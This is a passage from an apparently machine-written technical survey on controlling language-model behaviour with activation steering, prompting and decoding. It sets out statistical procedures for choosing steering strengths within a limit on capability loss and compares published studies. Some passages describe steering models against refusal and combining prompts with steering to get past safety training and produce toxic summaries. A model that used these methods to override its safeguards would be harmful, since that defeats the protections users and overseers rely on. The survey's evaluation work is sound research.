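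*An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking* (2025) found that raising δ above its default in three older methods doubled or tripled perplexity but made the watermark only slightly harder to remove. *BiMark* (2025) found that the quality of summaries and translations also fell significantly as δ increased, except with methods designed to leave the average token probabilities unchanged.

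*Learning to Watermark* (2025) plots detection against perplexity over a range of watermark strengths (δ). Its method detected every watermarked text at a much lower strength than the standard method needed. The plot is more informative than a comparison at one fixed δ because readers can choose any detection rate and compare the two methods' perplexity at that rate.

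## Finding the strongest setting within a capability limit

Each point on a trade-off curve is an estimate from a limited number of questions, so the strongest setting that appears to stay within the capability limit ε may actually exceed it. A deployer can guard against this by searching for the setting with the largest behavioural effect within the limit, then checking it on questions not used in the search.

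### The procedure

1. Decide which behaviour to change, which tasks to protect and how large a loss is acceptable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises setting this limit before seeing any data and tying it to a practical requirement instead of a round number.
2. Split the data. A steering vector needs three separate sets of behavioural examples: one to build it, one to compare strengths and one for the final test. Each protected task needs two sets of questions, one for selection and one for the final test.
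3. Run the unsteered model and every strength on the selection data. Discard any strength at which the text breaks down.
4. For each remaining strength, calculate the change in accuracy on every protected task and the lower confidence bound on that change. Keep the strength only if all the bounds are above −ε.
5. Choose the remaining strength with the largest behavioural effect. If none remains, leave the model unsteered.
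6. Freeze the whole setting, including the vector, the layer, the prompt template and the decoding rule.
7. Test the frozen setting once on the held-out data. If it fails, do not use those results to choose another.

If $E(s)$ is the behavioural effect at strength $s$ and $\Delta A_k(s)$ is the change in accuracy on task $k$, steps 4 and 5 amount to

$$s^* = \arg\max_s E(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_k \text{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(s)\big] \ge -\varepsilon$$

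where $\text{LCB}_{95}$ is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

For activation steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then maximising the effect below that strength while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. Some researchers do only the first step. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts each validation example at a strength of 15, lowers it by one at a time until the output stops repeating itself, and uses the average over all examples. This method doesn't limit the loss of accuracy, and the average can be too strong for many inputs. If half of the examples tolerate strengths up to 10 and the other half up to 14, the average of 12 is too strong for the first half.

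Step 4 uses a lower bound because a small test can easily miss a loss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes a test for detecting small drops in accuracy, but showing that a loss stays within the limit requires the whole range of plausible losses to lie within it.

The range is much narrower if the deployer compares answers to the same questions, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. Give each question −1 if steering turns a correct answer into a wrong one, +1 if it does the reverse and 0 otherwise. Let $d$ be the average of these scores, which is the net change in accuracy. Let $f$ be the share of questions that change in either direction, which *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls flips. With $n$ questions,

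$$\text{lower bound} \approx d - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{f - d^2}{n}}$$

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many answers flip between right and wrong. If 5% flip, the variance of the accuracy difference is about 0.05 per question. If the two runs were independent, each with 80% accuracy, it would be 0.32, so ignoring the pairing would require more than six times as many questions to get an equally narrow interval.

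### A worked selection

The next table extends the invented anti-sycophancy example from the first section, with a capability limit of three points. The accuracy figures from that example are now results on a maths test, and the table adds a knowledge test. Each test has 1,500 selection questions. Lower bounds are in brackets, and all changes are in percentage points.

| Strength | Behavioural effect | Change in knowledge | Change in maths | Maths answers that flip | Within the limit? |
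|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −0.1 (−0.8) | −0.5 (−1.5) | 4% | Yes |
| 2 | 17 | −0.4 (−1.4) | −1.0 (−2.3) | 7% | Yes |
| 3 | 25 | −0.9 (−2.1) | −2.5 (−4.1) | 10% | No |
| 4 | 31 | −2.1 (−3.6) | −5.0 (−7.0) | 16% | No |
| 5 | 27 | −7.0 (−8.9) | −14.0 (−16.5) | 26% | No |

At strength 2, 60 maths answers went from correct to wrong and 45 went from wrong to correct. That gives $d$ = −0.01 and $f$ = 0.07, so the lower bound is

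$$-0.01 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.07 - 0.0001}{1500}} \approx -0.023$$

or −2.3 points, which is within the limit.

Treating the figures as exact, as in the first section, gives a maximum strength of 3 and a steerability budget of 25 points. Allowing for sampling error reduces the budget to 17 points, because the true maths loss at strength 3 could plausibly be as large as 4.1 points. It would take about 15,000 maths questions to show that the true loss is below three points when the measured loss is 2.5.

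The deployer fixes the strength at 2 and tests it on new data. Suppose the behavioural effect is 16 points, with an interval from 11 to 21, and the lower bounds are −1.6 for knowledge and −2.7 for maths. The setting passes, and the deployer should report these figures rather than those from the selection data.

If the held-out maths loss had been 1.8 points, the bound would have been −3.1 and the setting would have failed. Switching to strength 1 because it looks better on the same held-out questions would mean using those questions to choose the setting, so they could no longer test it independently. The deployer would need new questions or a fallback rule written in advance.

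### Raj's test of the procedure

Raj applied this procedure to seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards and coordination with other AI systems. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 combinations, and Raj looked for the best setting for each combination at limits of one, three and five points.

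The steering used averaged-difference vectors. The sycophancy data had 900 examples for building the vector, 300 for selection and 300 for the final test. The corrigibility data had only 204, 68 and 68. The behavioural score was the probability that the model assigned to whichever of two answers showed the behaviour.

Raj first chose a layer for each behaviour using only behavioural data. He scanned all layers at α = −1 and α = +1 to find a promising region, then searched nine layers more closely at nine strengths from −2 to 2. The selected layers ranged from 11 to 16 in the three 32-layer models and from 17 to 19 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5. Raj then measured accuracy at each strength on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), using about 1,500 selection questions per test.

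Fixing the layer first keeps the search small, but another layer might have had almost the same effect with less loss of capability. Raj's settings are therefore the best among the strengths tested at the chosen layer, and it may be possible to steer the model further within the capability limit.

A nonzero setting survived if the held-out data showed a behavioural effect clearly above zero and every capability bound stayed within the limit.

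| Capability limit | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Survived both held-out checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects were similar on the selection data and on new data. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was ρ = 0.945. Rank correlation can be high even if every effect shrinks, but the average effect barely changed, from 12.5 points to 12.4.

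Capability was less stable than the behavioural effect. At the one-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, but only nine passed the capability check. At the three-point limit, 48 of 55 kept their effect and 44 passed the capability check. Raising the limit from three points to five added only three surviving settings.

Some of these failures are likely because the selection rule picks the setting with the largest effect, which is often close to the limit. If a setting's expected lower bound is exactly −ε, the setting will pass a new test about half the time. A deployer can improve these odds by using a stricter limit during selection than in the final test.

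The numbers are too small to rank the models. With a one-point limit, four of Mistral's five settings survived and none of Llama 2's three did. With a three-point limit, Mistral had the lowest survival rate, with eight of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, with 12 of 14. The test closest to the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other models, so applying the limit to only one of these tests would have allowed settings that hurt performance on the other.

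### How many questions a limit requires

Raj suggests that survival at one point may have been low partly because the confidence bounds were too wide, and not only because steering did damage. A simple calculation shows how large this problem can be. Suppose that 5% of answers flip, equally in both directions, so that the true loss is zero. With 1,500 questions, the half-width of the 95% interval is

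$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{1500}} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 points. Even if the test measures a change of exactly zero, the lower bound is −1.1, and the setting fails a one-point limit. To bring the half-width down to the limit, the deployer needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 f}{\varepsilon^2}$$

questions. With $f$ = 0.05 that is about 1,900 for a one-point limit and about 210 for a three-point limit, because tripling the limit divides the number by nine.

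These question counts are minimums. With 1,900 questions, the setting passes only if the measured change is zero or better, which happens about half the time when the true change is zero. Replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula gives the number of questions needed to raise that chance to 80%.

| Goal, if the true loss is zero and 5% of answers flip | 1-point limit | 3-point limit |
|---|---|---|
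| Pass when the measured change is exactly zero | 1,900 | 210 |
| 80% chance of passing one test | 3,900 | 440 |
| 80% chance of passing three tests | 5,900 each | 650 each |

The deployer needs more questions to test a setting that causes a real loss than to test a harmless one under the same limit, because the true loss is closer to the limit and leaves less room for sampling error. If the true loss is two points and the limit is three, the deployer needs as many questions as for a harmless setting with a limit of one point.

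Flip rates vary widely. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared 1,707 pairs of test results from compressed models and their originals. The median flip rate was 4.8% in newer compressed versions of Llama 3.1 and 13.7% in older community-made models. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. Steering may cause more or fewer flips than compression, so the deployer should measure the rate in a small trial before deciding how many questions to use.

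Singh calculates that a test on MMLU, where the median flip rate was 14%, needs 8,656 questions for a one-point limit and 962 for a three-point limit. These sample sizes allow a 5% chance of a false pass, compared with 2.5% in the table above. Singh says they give an 80% chance of showing that neither model is worse than the other by more than the limit. The formula gives about 60% for that two-way test, but 80% is correct for a deployer who only wants to rule out a loss.

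A different problem with very small tests is that their confidence intervals can be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals based on the normal distribution that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Raj used this method, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing questions at random from the original set.

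Weak steering makes this worse because it flips few answers. If nothing flips in 100 questions, both methods give an interval of zero width, and the setting passes any limit. But steering that spoils 3% of answers would leave all 100 unchanged about 5% of the time. By an exact calculation, a deployer needs about 120 questions with no flips to rule out a three-point loss, and about 370 to rule out a one-point loss.

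Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get all ten wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. A deployer who uses the bootstrap should resample whole passages instead of single questions.

### Several tests and many settings

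Requiring a setting to pass several tests does not raise the chance of accepting one that breaks the limit. Such a setting breaks the limit on at least one test, and it can be accepted only if it passes that test by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time with a 95% interval. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) prove the general version of this rule in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*.

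Requiring a setting to pass several tests makes a good setting more likely to fail by chance. The table shows how often a setting with no true loss would pass with 1,500 questions per test. The tests use different questions, so their sampling errors are independent and the probabilities of passing each one multiply.

| Answers that flip | One test, 1-point limit | Three tests, 1-point limit | Three tests, 3-point limit |
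|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 92% | over 99% |
| 2% | 78% | 48% | over 99% |
| 5% | 41% | 7% | over 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 1% | 88% |

Many of the 15 settings that failed Raj's capability check with a one-point limit may have done no real harm, depending on how many answers they flipped. Chance alone is less likely to explain the 11 failures with a three-point limit, unless those settings flipped many answers.

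Comparing many settings creates the opposite risk, because each additional harmful setting makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. In an example from Farzaneh and Simeone, 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false pass, have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one. Choosing the setting with the largest behavioural effect makes false passes more dangerous in steering, because the strongest settings are usually both the most effective and the most harmful.

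The held-out test solves the problem because it is run on only one setting. Its chance of a false pass stays at 2.5% no matter how many settings the deployer compared during selection. The ban on reselection matters because trying five settings on the held-out data would bring back the original risk.

A deployer who wants a fallback can use fixed-sequence testing. Before looking at the held-out data, they list the settings in order, normally from weakest to strongest. They test each in turn, stop at the first failure, and may deploy any setting that passed. The overall chance of approving a harmful setting stays at 2.5%, because this requires the first harmful setting on the list to pass. In the worked example, a failure at strength 2 would leave strength 1 approved. But if strength 1 failed by chance, testing would stop with no setting approved.

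The Bonferroni correction can be used without ordering the settings. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of settings, so with five settings each one gets 0.5% instead of 2.5%. This makes every interval about 31% wider, and restoring the original width takes about 70% more questions.

### Did the vectors themselves cause the effects?

To check that the effects did not come simply from disturbing the model, Raj compared the 109 nonzero settings with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind per setting. Two kinds were random directions, matched to the steering vector by either length or off-target KL. For the third, Raj randomly swapped the positive and negative labels in about half the example pairs, rebuilt the vector, and rescaled it to the original vector's length.

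The steering vectors had an average effect of 12.4 points on held-out data.

| Control | Average effect (points) | Settings where the steering vector beat nearly all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | 0.1 | 96% |
| Random direction, same off-target KL | 0.3 | 84% |
| Shuffled labels, same length | 0.1 | 72% |

The averages are limited evidence because a random direction is about as likely to reduce a behaviour as to increase it, so large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. The last column is more informative because it compares each steering vector with the 97.5th percentile of its own controls, though with only 20 controls, that percentile is close to the best control's result.

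Shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat, especially in Llama 3.1, where the real vector did so in only 53% of settings. This is probably because randomly swapping labels rarely cancels the behaviour completely, and scaling the resulting vector to full length amplifies what remains. Most effects thus depend on the vector's direction, but in about a quarter of settings, a vector built from shuffled labels could do roughly as well.

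Raj also measured how steering one behaviour affected the other six, in 1,176 combinations of behaviours, models and layers. Steering one behaviour was more likely to move another in the same direction when their vectors were more similar, but the correlation was only 0.29. Similarity had almost no correlation with the size of the effect (0.04). These correlations are too weak for vector comparisons to replace measuring side effects.

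### What the protected tests missed

Raj tested the settings selected at the three-point limit on tasks that had not been used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, and rose more at higher relative strengths.

Only 14 of the 56 GSM8K results had confidence intervals that excluded zero. This is weak evidence that the other settings preserved performance, because the model answered just 64 problems at each setting. If 20% of answers change between right and wrong and the true loss is ten points, the expected interval runs from about −21 to +1, so a single interval that includes zero doesn't rule out a serious loss. The average across settings is more informative, but all 56 results come from the same 64 problems, so a different selection of problems could have given a noticeably different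 average.

The average also includes the 15 nonzero settings that failed the held-out checks at the three-point limit. A deployer following the procedure would have rejected those, so the loss among settings they would use could be smaller.

The protected tests probably missed the damage because they require very little writing, which is also why MMLU scores did not respond to Bhandari and Wade's steering. A deployer whose assistant solves problems in writing should include a task that requires this among the protected tests from the start.

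The effects on behaviour did not always carry over to new questions either. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. Of 16 results, 14 moved in the intended direction, nine of them clearly. Vectors that had worked clearly on their own subject typically kept just under half of their effect on the other. In Mistral, an anti-sycophancy vector built from research questions made the model slightly *more* sycophantic about politics. Steering for and against hallucination did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with seven of eight results clearly in the intended direction.

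The failures were larger in free-form answers. The next table adds refusal and hallucination to the sycophancy scores from the first section, which a blinded AI judge gave on a scale from 0 to 4. Each model answered 24 prompts per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

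Steering towards sycophancy increased it, and steering against it reduced it. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal. Hallucination increased with steering in either direction, which suggests that the intervention may simply have made the answers worse. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so small differences in the table mean little.

When Raj steered Llama 3.1 against refusal, seven of 24 answers were still running after 4,096 tokens. When Raj steered it towards hallucination, five of 24 were. Raj removed these prompts from all three conditions before judging, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves the worst failures out of the scores. An assistant that gets stuck on 29% of requests is unusable, even if it scores well on MMLU.

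### Using the procedure for prompts

When steering with prompts, the deployer chooses from a finite list of complete system prompts instead of a range of strengths. Each prompt is a separate setting, even if it differs from another by only one sentence or the order of its rules. The behavioural examples used to write the prompts play the same role as the data used to build a steering vector, so the deployer should not reuse them for selection or the final test. The frozen setting includes the exact text of the prompt and any tool descriptions and conversation history that the software adds.

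Prompts are easy to write in large numbers, and testing more of them makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. In one example, Farzaneh and Simeone had a larger model write 100 prompts for classifying film reviews with Llama 3 8B, then looked for the shortest prompt with an error rate of at most 20%. They used 1,000 reviews to narrow down and order the candidates and another 1,000 to test them. The procedure found shorter acceptable prompts when the order was partly based on another model's predictions of which prompts were likely to be reliable.

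The example keeps the *false discovery rate*, the average share of approved prompts that break the limit, at or below 10%. This does not guarantee that the chance of deploying a bad prompt is at most 10%, because the deployer picks the shortest approved prompt, which is more likely than the others to be a mistake if short prompts are generally less reliable. Someone who will deploy a single prompt should freeze it and test it alone on fresh data, or use fixed-sequence testing.

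For fixed-sequence testing, a deployer could order the prompts by length, number of constraints or measured loss on the selection data. The order affects how soon testing stops but doesn't affect the error guarantee if the deployer chooses the order before seeing the held-out results.

### Using the procedure for decoding

The procedure can use a guidance weight, or the N in best-of-N sampling, directly as the strength. The protected tests must run the complete decoding process, including the reward model that picks among the answers. That reward model cannot also be used to measure capability, because its scores are subject to over-optimisation.

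Random sampling is another source of error, because the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of answers from the same model as a check. A deployer could apply this check to steering by running the unsteered model twice and counting the answers that flip between correct and wrong. If 6% of answers flip between two unsteered runs and 7% flip between an unsteered run and a steered one, most of the flips come from sampling.

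Sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers eventually stop helping much, because the choice of questions becomes the main source of error. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, just to make the results steadier. Lowering it changes the model under test, and the deployer needs to know how the model performs at the temperature customers will get.

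With several answers per question, the scores are no longer limited to −1, 0 or +1, so the flip formula does not apply. The deployer should average the answers to each question, subtract the unsteered average from the steered one, and calculate the interval from those differences.

For format masking, the choice is whether to use the mask, or which of several grammars to use. One search can also cover settings from different methods, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five prompts, four multipliers and three guidance weights make 60 combinations. The deployer should freeze the chosen combination and test it as a whole, because a prompt and a vector that each stay within the three-point limit alone may exceed it together.

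## Choosing between prompting, activation steering and decoding-time control

A deployer with limited time has to choose which method to try first, because they cannot test every combination of prompt, multiplier and guidance weight. Performance losses reported in separate studies are a poor guide, since the studies use different models, target behaviours and tests. In a few recent studies that compared several methods on the same models and inputs, prompting was usually the better choice for adding something to a model's answers, but not for removing toxic language or overriding a habit learned in training.

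### Nineteen activation methods against a prompt

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen edit activations, two use prompts and two retrain the weights. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures the intended effect and eleven measure side effects. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

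The target behaviours were 500 concepts for the model to express in its answers. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, with the concept present in only one answer of each pair. The activation methods used these pairs as training data. For the main prompting method, the same language model turned the concept into an instruction. The steered models then answered ordinary requests, and GPT-4o mini scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

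The eleven side-effect metrics cover relevance to the request, fluency, knowledge, truthfulness, language understanding, maths, instruction following, two kinds of social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones. If $x_j(0)$ is the unsteered score on metric $j$, $x_j(s)$ the steered score and $R_j$ the metric's range, the composite side effect is

$$D(s) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(s)}{R_j}$$

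with the sign reversed for metrics on which lower is better. The range is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. A composite of 0.10 therefore means that the metrics worsened by an average of ten percentage points of their ranges. Improvements count as negative losses, so a gain on one metric can cancel a loss on another.

On both models, any activation method that had a larger effect than the main prompt also had a larger composite side effect. One of the strongest activation methods was A-PSR, which Heyman and Vandeputte designed to imitate prompting (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026). They noticed that a prompt changes the hidden state strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while an ordinary steering vector pushes equally at every token. A-PSR uses prompts that worked to learn a direction for each layer and a gate that sets the size of the push at each token.

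Heyman and Vandeputte report that their approach compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. AxBench scores only the concept, relevance and fluency. In SteerScope, A-PSR also beat the prompt on AxBench's overall score. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, but its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12.

The next table shows part of the trade-off for Gemma-2-2B on English requests. All three columns use the scale from 0 to 2.

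| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS (vector trained on preferences) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Averaged-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

RePS and the written prompt had similar effects, but RePS lost more than four times as much relevance. The averaged-difference vector had a third of the written prompt's effect and still lost more relevance and fluency. Methods that learn from the steered model's behaviour generally had better trade-offs than those that only compute a direction from activations. The wording of a prompt also matters, since the fixed prompt had a smaller effect than the written one and lost nearly three times as much relevance.

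#### How far the result depends on the scoring

Equal weights may not suit a deployer who cares far more about maths than social bias. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other setting had both a larger effect and a smaller composite side effect than the prompt. When all weightings were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws produced no such setting on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, this share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Some activation methods also beat the prompt on individual capabilities, so a deployer with one or two critical tasks should test those tasks directly.

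A deployer who needs a larger effect than the prompt gives may choose A-PSR and accept its side effects. But an average loss of 12 points means that at least one metric worsened by 12 points or more, so A-PSR at this strength would exceed a three-point limit on that metric. Yang and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best combination of concept, relevance and fluency, without considering the other metrics. A weaker setting might stay within the limit.

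The choice of models and layers also matters. All the single-layer methods acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one, and some of them might have worked better at another layer. The ranking of the methods varied more between side-effect metrics on the smaller model. Yang and colleagues suggest that this model may have scored too low on some tests to show much damage. Both models date from 2024, and newer models follow long lists of instructions far more reliably, so prompting may work better on them.

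Weak steering sometimes improved off-target scores. To test whether any small disturbance would do this, Yang and colleagues reversed the steering directions and measured MMLU again on the smaller model. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, so they depended on the particular concept. A deployer may find a weak setting with no measurable loss, but can't assume that such a setting exists for every vector.

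The methods also need different amounts of data. Averaged-difference vectors built from as few as six labelled answers kept a relatively large share of the effect they had with all 144, but that full effect was small. A-PSR needed more of the data to approach its full effect.

### Adding a concept and removing one

SteerScope covered only adding concepts, but a deployer who wants less sycophancy needs to remove one. Macocco and colleagues tested both adding and removing, and found that the ranking of the methods reversed between the two.

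The experiments compared prompting, light fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering on three sizes of Qwen3 and on the small model SmolLM3-3B. Each model was tested after pretraining alone and again after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. In the adding task, the models answered requests such as "Tell a story" while the method pushed them towards one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or doctors. In the removal task, the models continued prompts that other researchers had written to provoke toxic text. A larger language model scored the answers from 0 to 2.

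In the pretrained models, activation steering could add the concept, but often by repeating it, as in "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." In the instruction-tuned models, it barely raised the concept score, which is the main reason their answers stayed fluent and relevant. Prompting and fine-tuning did better on both concept and fluency. For toxicity, however, all three kinds of activation steering beat prompting and fine-tuning, and had at least a mild effect even in the instruction-tuned models.

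SteerScope suggests that simple vectors steer instruction-tuned models less strongly than learned vectors do. Both of its models were instruction-tuned, and A-PSR still raised the concept score by at least 1.2 points out of a possible 2, while the averaged-difference vector raised it by only 0.31 on the smaller model. Macocco and colleagues tested only an averaged-difference method and two methods that fit their edits to sets of example sentences, so their result doesn't rule out strong effects from newer methods.

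Activation steering removed more toxicity than prompting, but the study also doesn't show that it did so with an equal loss of performance. The fluency scores come from the adding task, and the judge model's own safety training often prevented it from scoring instruction following on toxic text. The earlier experiments with DSAS are somewhat reassuring, because plain averaged-difference vectors halved toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B and lowered its MMLU score by about two points.

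The prompts in the removal task were simple instructions such as "You are always nice", and Macocco and colleagues note that more sophisticated prompts might do better. They also tested removing only one thing. For sycophancy, a vector also beat a prompt in Llama 2 13B, but only slightly.

#### Can the scores be trusted?

To check the judge model, the researchers scored a random sample of answers without knowing which method had produced them. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

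| Score | Kappa | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Concept added | 0.78 | 84% |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 69% |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 85% |
| Toxicity removed | 0.86 | 86% |

The human raters agreed with each other at 0.82 on a small shared set. The judge was least reliable on instruction following, where it scored answers too high. In 176 cases it gave full marks to an answer that the human rater scored 1, often because the answer only restated the request. For instance, one model that was asked to "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief".

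The study also gives a strong reason not to use perplexity as the only measure of fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity's rank correlation with the judge's fluency scores was zero. A passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of only 4.3, because each word was easy to predict. The fluent question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.3, so a limit on perplexity alone could reject it and accept the repetitive passage.

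Another measure that takes little compute, the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), was much better. Its correlation with fluency was 0.81. It worked because the failures in this study were mostly crude repetition, so it may miss subtler damage.

### Using a prompt and a vector together

Combining methods might give a deployer more of the intended effect with less damage. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested this on summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using averaged-difference vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. The table shows averages for the one-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles. Lower readability scores mean simpler text.

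| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Vector, strength 1 | Vector, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

At a steering strength of 2, the vector affected topic and sentiment much more than the prompt did. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective. Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, but steering strengths above 2 in either direction reduced it substantially. The models first invented facts that fitted the target, such as good news that was not in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target.

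Adding a prompt allows a weaker steering vector to produce the same effect. In Gemma 3 12B, bringing average sentiment to about 0.5 took a strength of roughly 1.5 with the vector alone, but only 0.5 with an encouraging prompt added. If the loss from the vector grows with the square of its strength, using a third of the strength avoids eight ninths of that loss. Braun and colleagues conclude that the combination gives the best balance at moderate strengths. At the same vector strength, however, the combination damaged the summaries more than the vector alone, so deployers benefit from adding a prompt only if they also reduce the vector's strength.

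Combining steering with prompting can also make misuse easier. Steering alone failed to produce coherent toxic summaries, because the strengths needed to overcome the models' safety training also made the text incoherent. With a prompt added, Llama 3B wrote toxic summaries at moderate steering strengths without becoming completely incoherent.

Testing a model on summaries doesn't show whether it has become worse at answering questions. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured this on 171 MMLU questions, with the models writing out their reasoning. They tried 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or professional. For activation steering they used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description of a behaviour into edits to a model's internal features. GPT-4o mini rated the responses for behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

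| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

In Sprejer and colleagues' experiments, simple prompting preserved accuracy, but on the larger model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02. They conclude that prompting gives the best balance, but such a small change is little evidence that prompting can alter behaviour with little loss of accuracy. The increase was small partly because some behaviours had no room to increase. For example, unsteered answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for being professional.

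On the smaller model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer improved all three scores, while on the larger one it recovered some accuracy but reduced the effect. Even with the prompt, accuracy was 11 points below the unsteered score on the smaller model and 6.5 points below on the larger one. The study tested only Auto Steer's default strength, so weaker edits might have lowered accuracy much less.

These results support starting with a prompt and adding a weak vector only if the prompt isn't enough. The vector may also make the prompt unnecessary. In the sycophancy experiment with Llama 2 13B, adding the prompt to the vector barely lowered the score further.

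### The case for activation steering

Unlike a prompt, a steering multiplier can be increased in small steps until the loss in task performance reaches the capability limit. Activation steering can also shift the model's behavior further than the prompts in these studies, which is why Yang and colleagues still consider it useful despite its side effects.

Those side effects may also be smaller if steering stops early. Zhu and Zhu applied steering vectors only to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next four, then let the model continue unsteered. They compared this with prompting and with steering throughout the answer, using four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Brief steering often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and preserved more accuracy. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then completed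 the refusal without further steering.

Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box. Steering was more effective at preventing harmful answers and at making the model write its final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, which makes it easier to prompt for a box than for plain text. The result on harmful answers fits this explanation, because there too the prompt had to overcome a strong opposing tendency.

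SteerScope did not include this short form of steering, which might have narrowed the gap with prompting. However, Zhu and Zhu's comparison of different durations allowed any steering strength that kept at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. A model that starts at 50% could lose ten points under that rule, so the experiment doesn't show how large an effect steering can have when the score may fall by at most three points.

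### The missing comparison with decoding-time control

None of the studies above includes decoding-time control. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary prompting with their method for amplifying a system prompt, which is equivalent to ordinary prompting at α = 0. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The off-topic test gives the assistant a role, such as answering medical questions, and checks whether it refuses everything else. The maths column shows accuracy when the prompt asks the model to perform well.

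| Setting | Instructions followed | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 71.8 | 17.9 | 98.9 | 83.5 |
| α = 1 | 80.3 | 60.6 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
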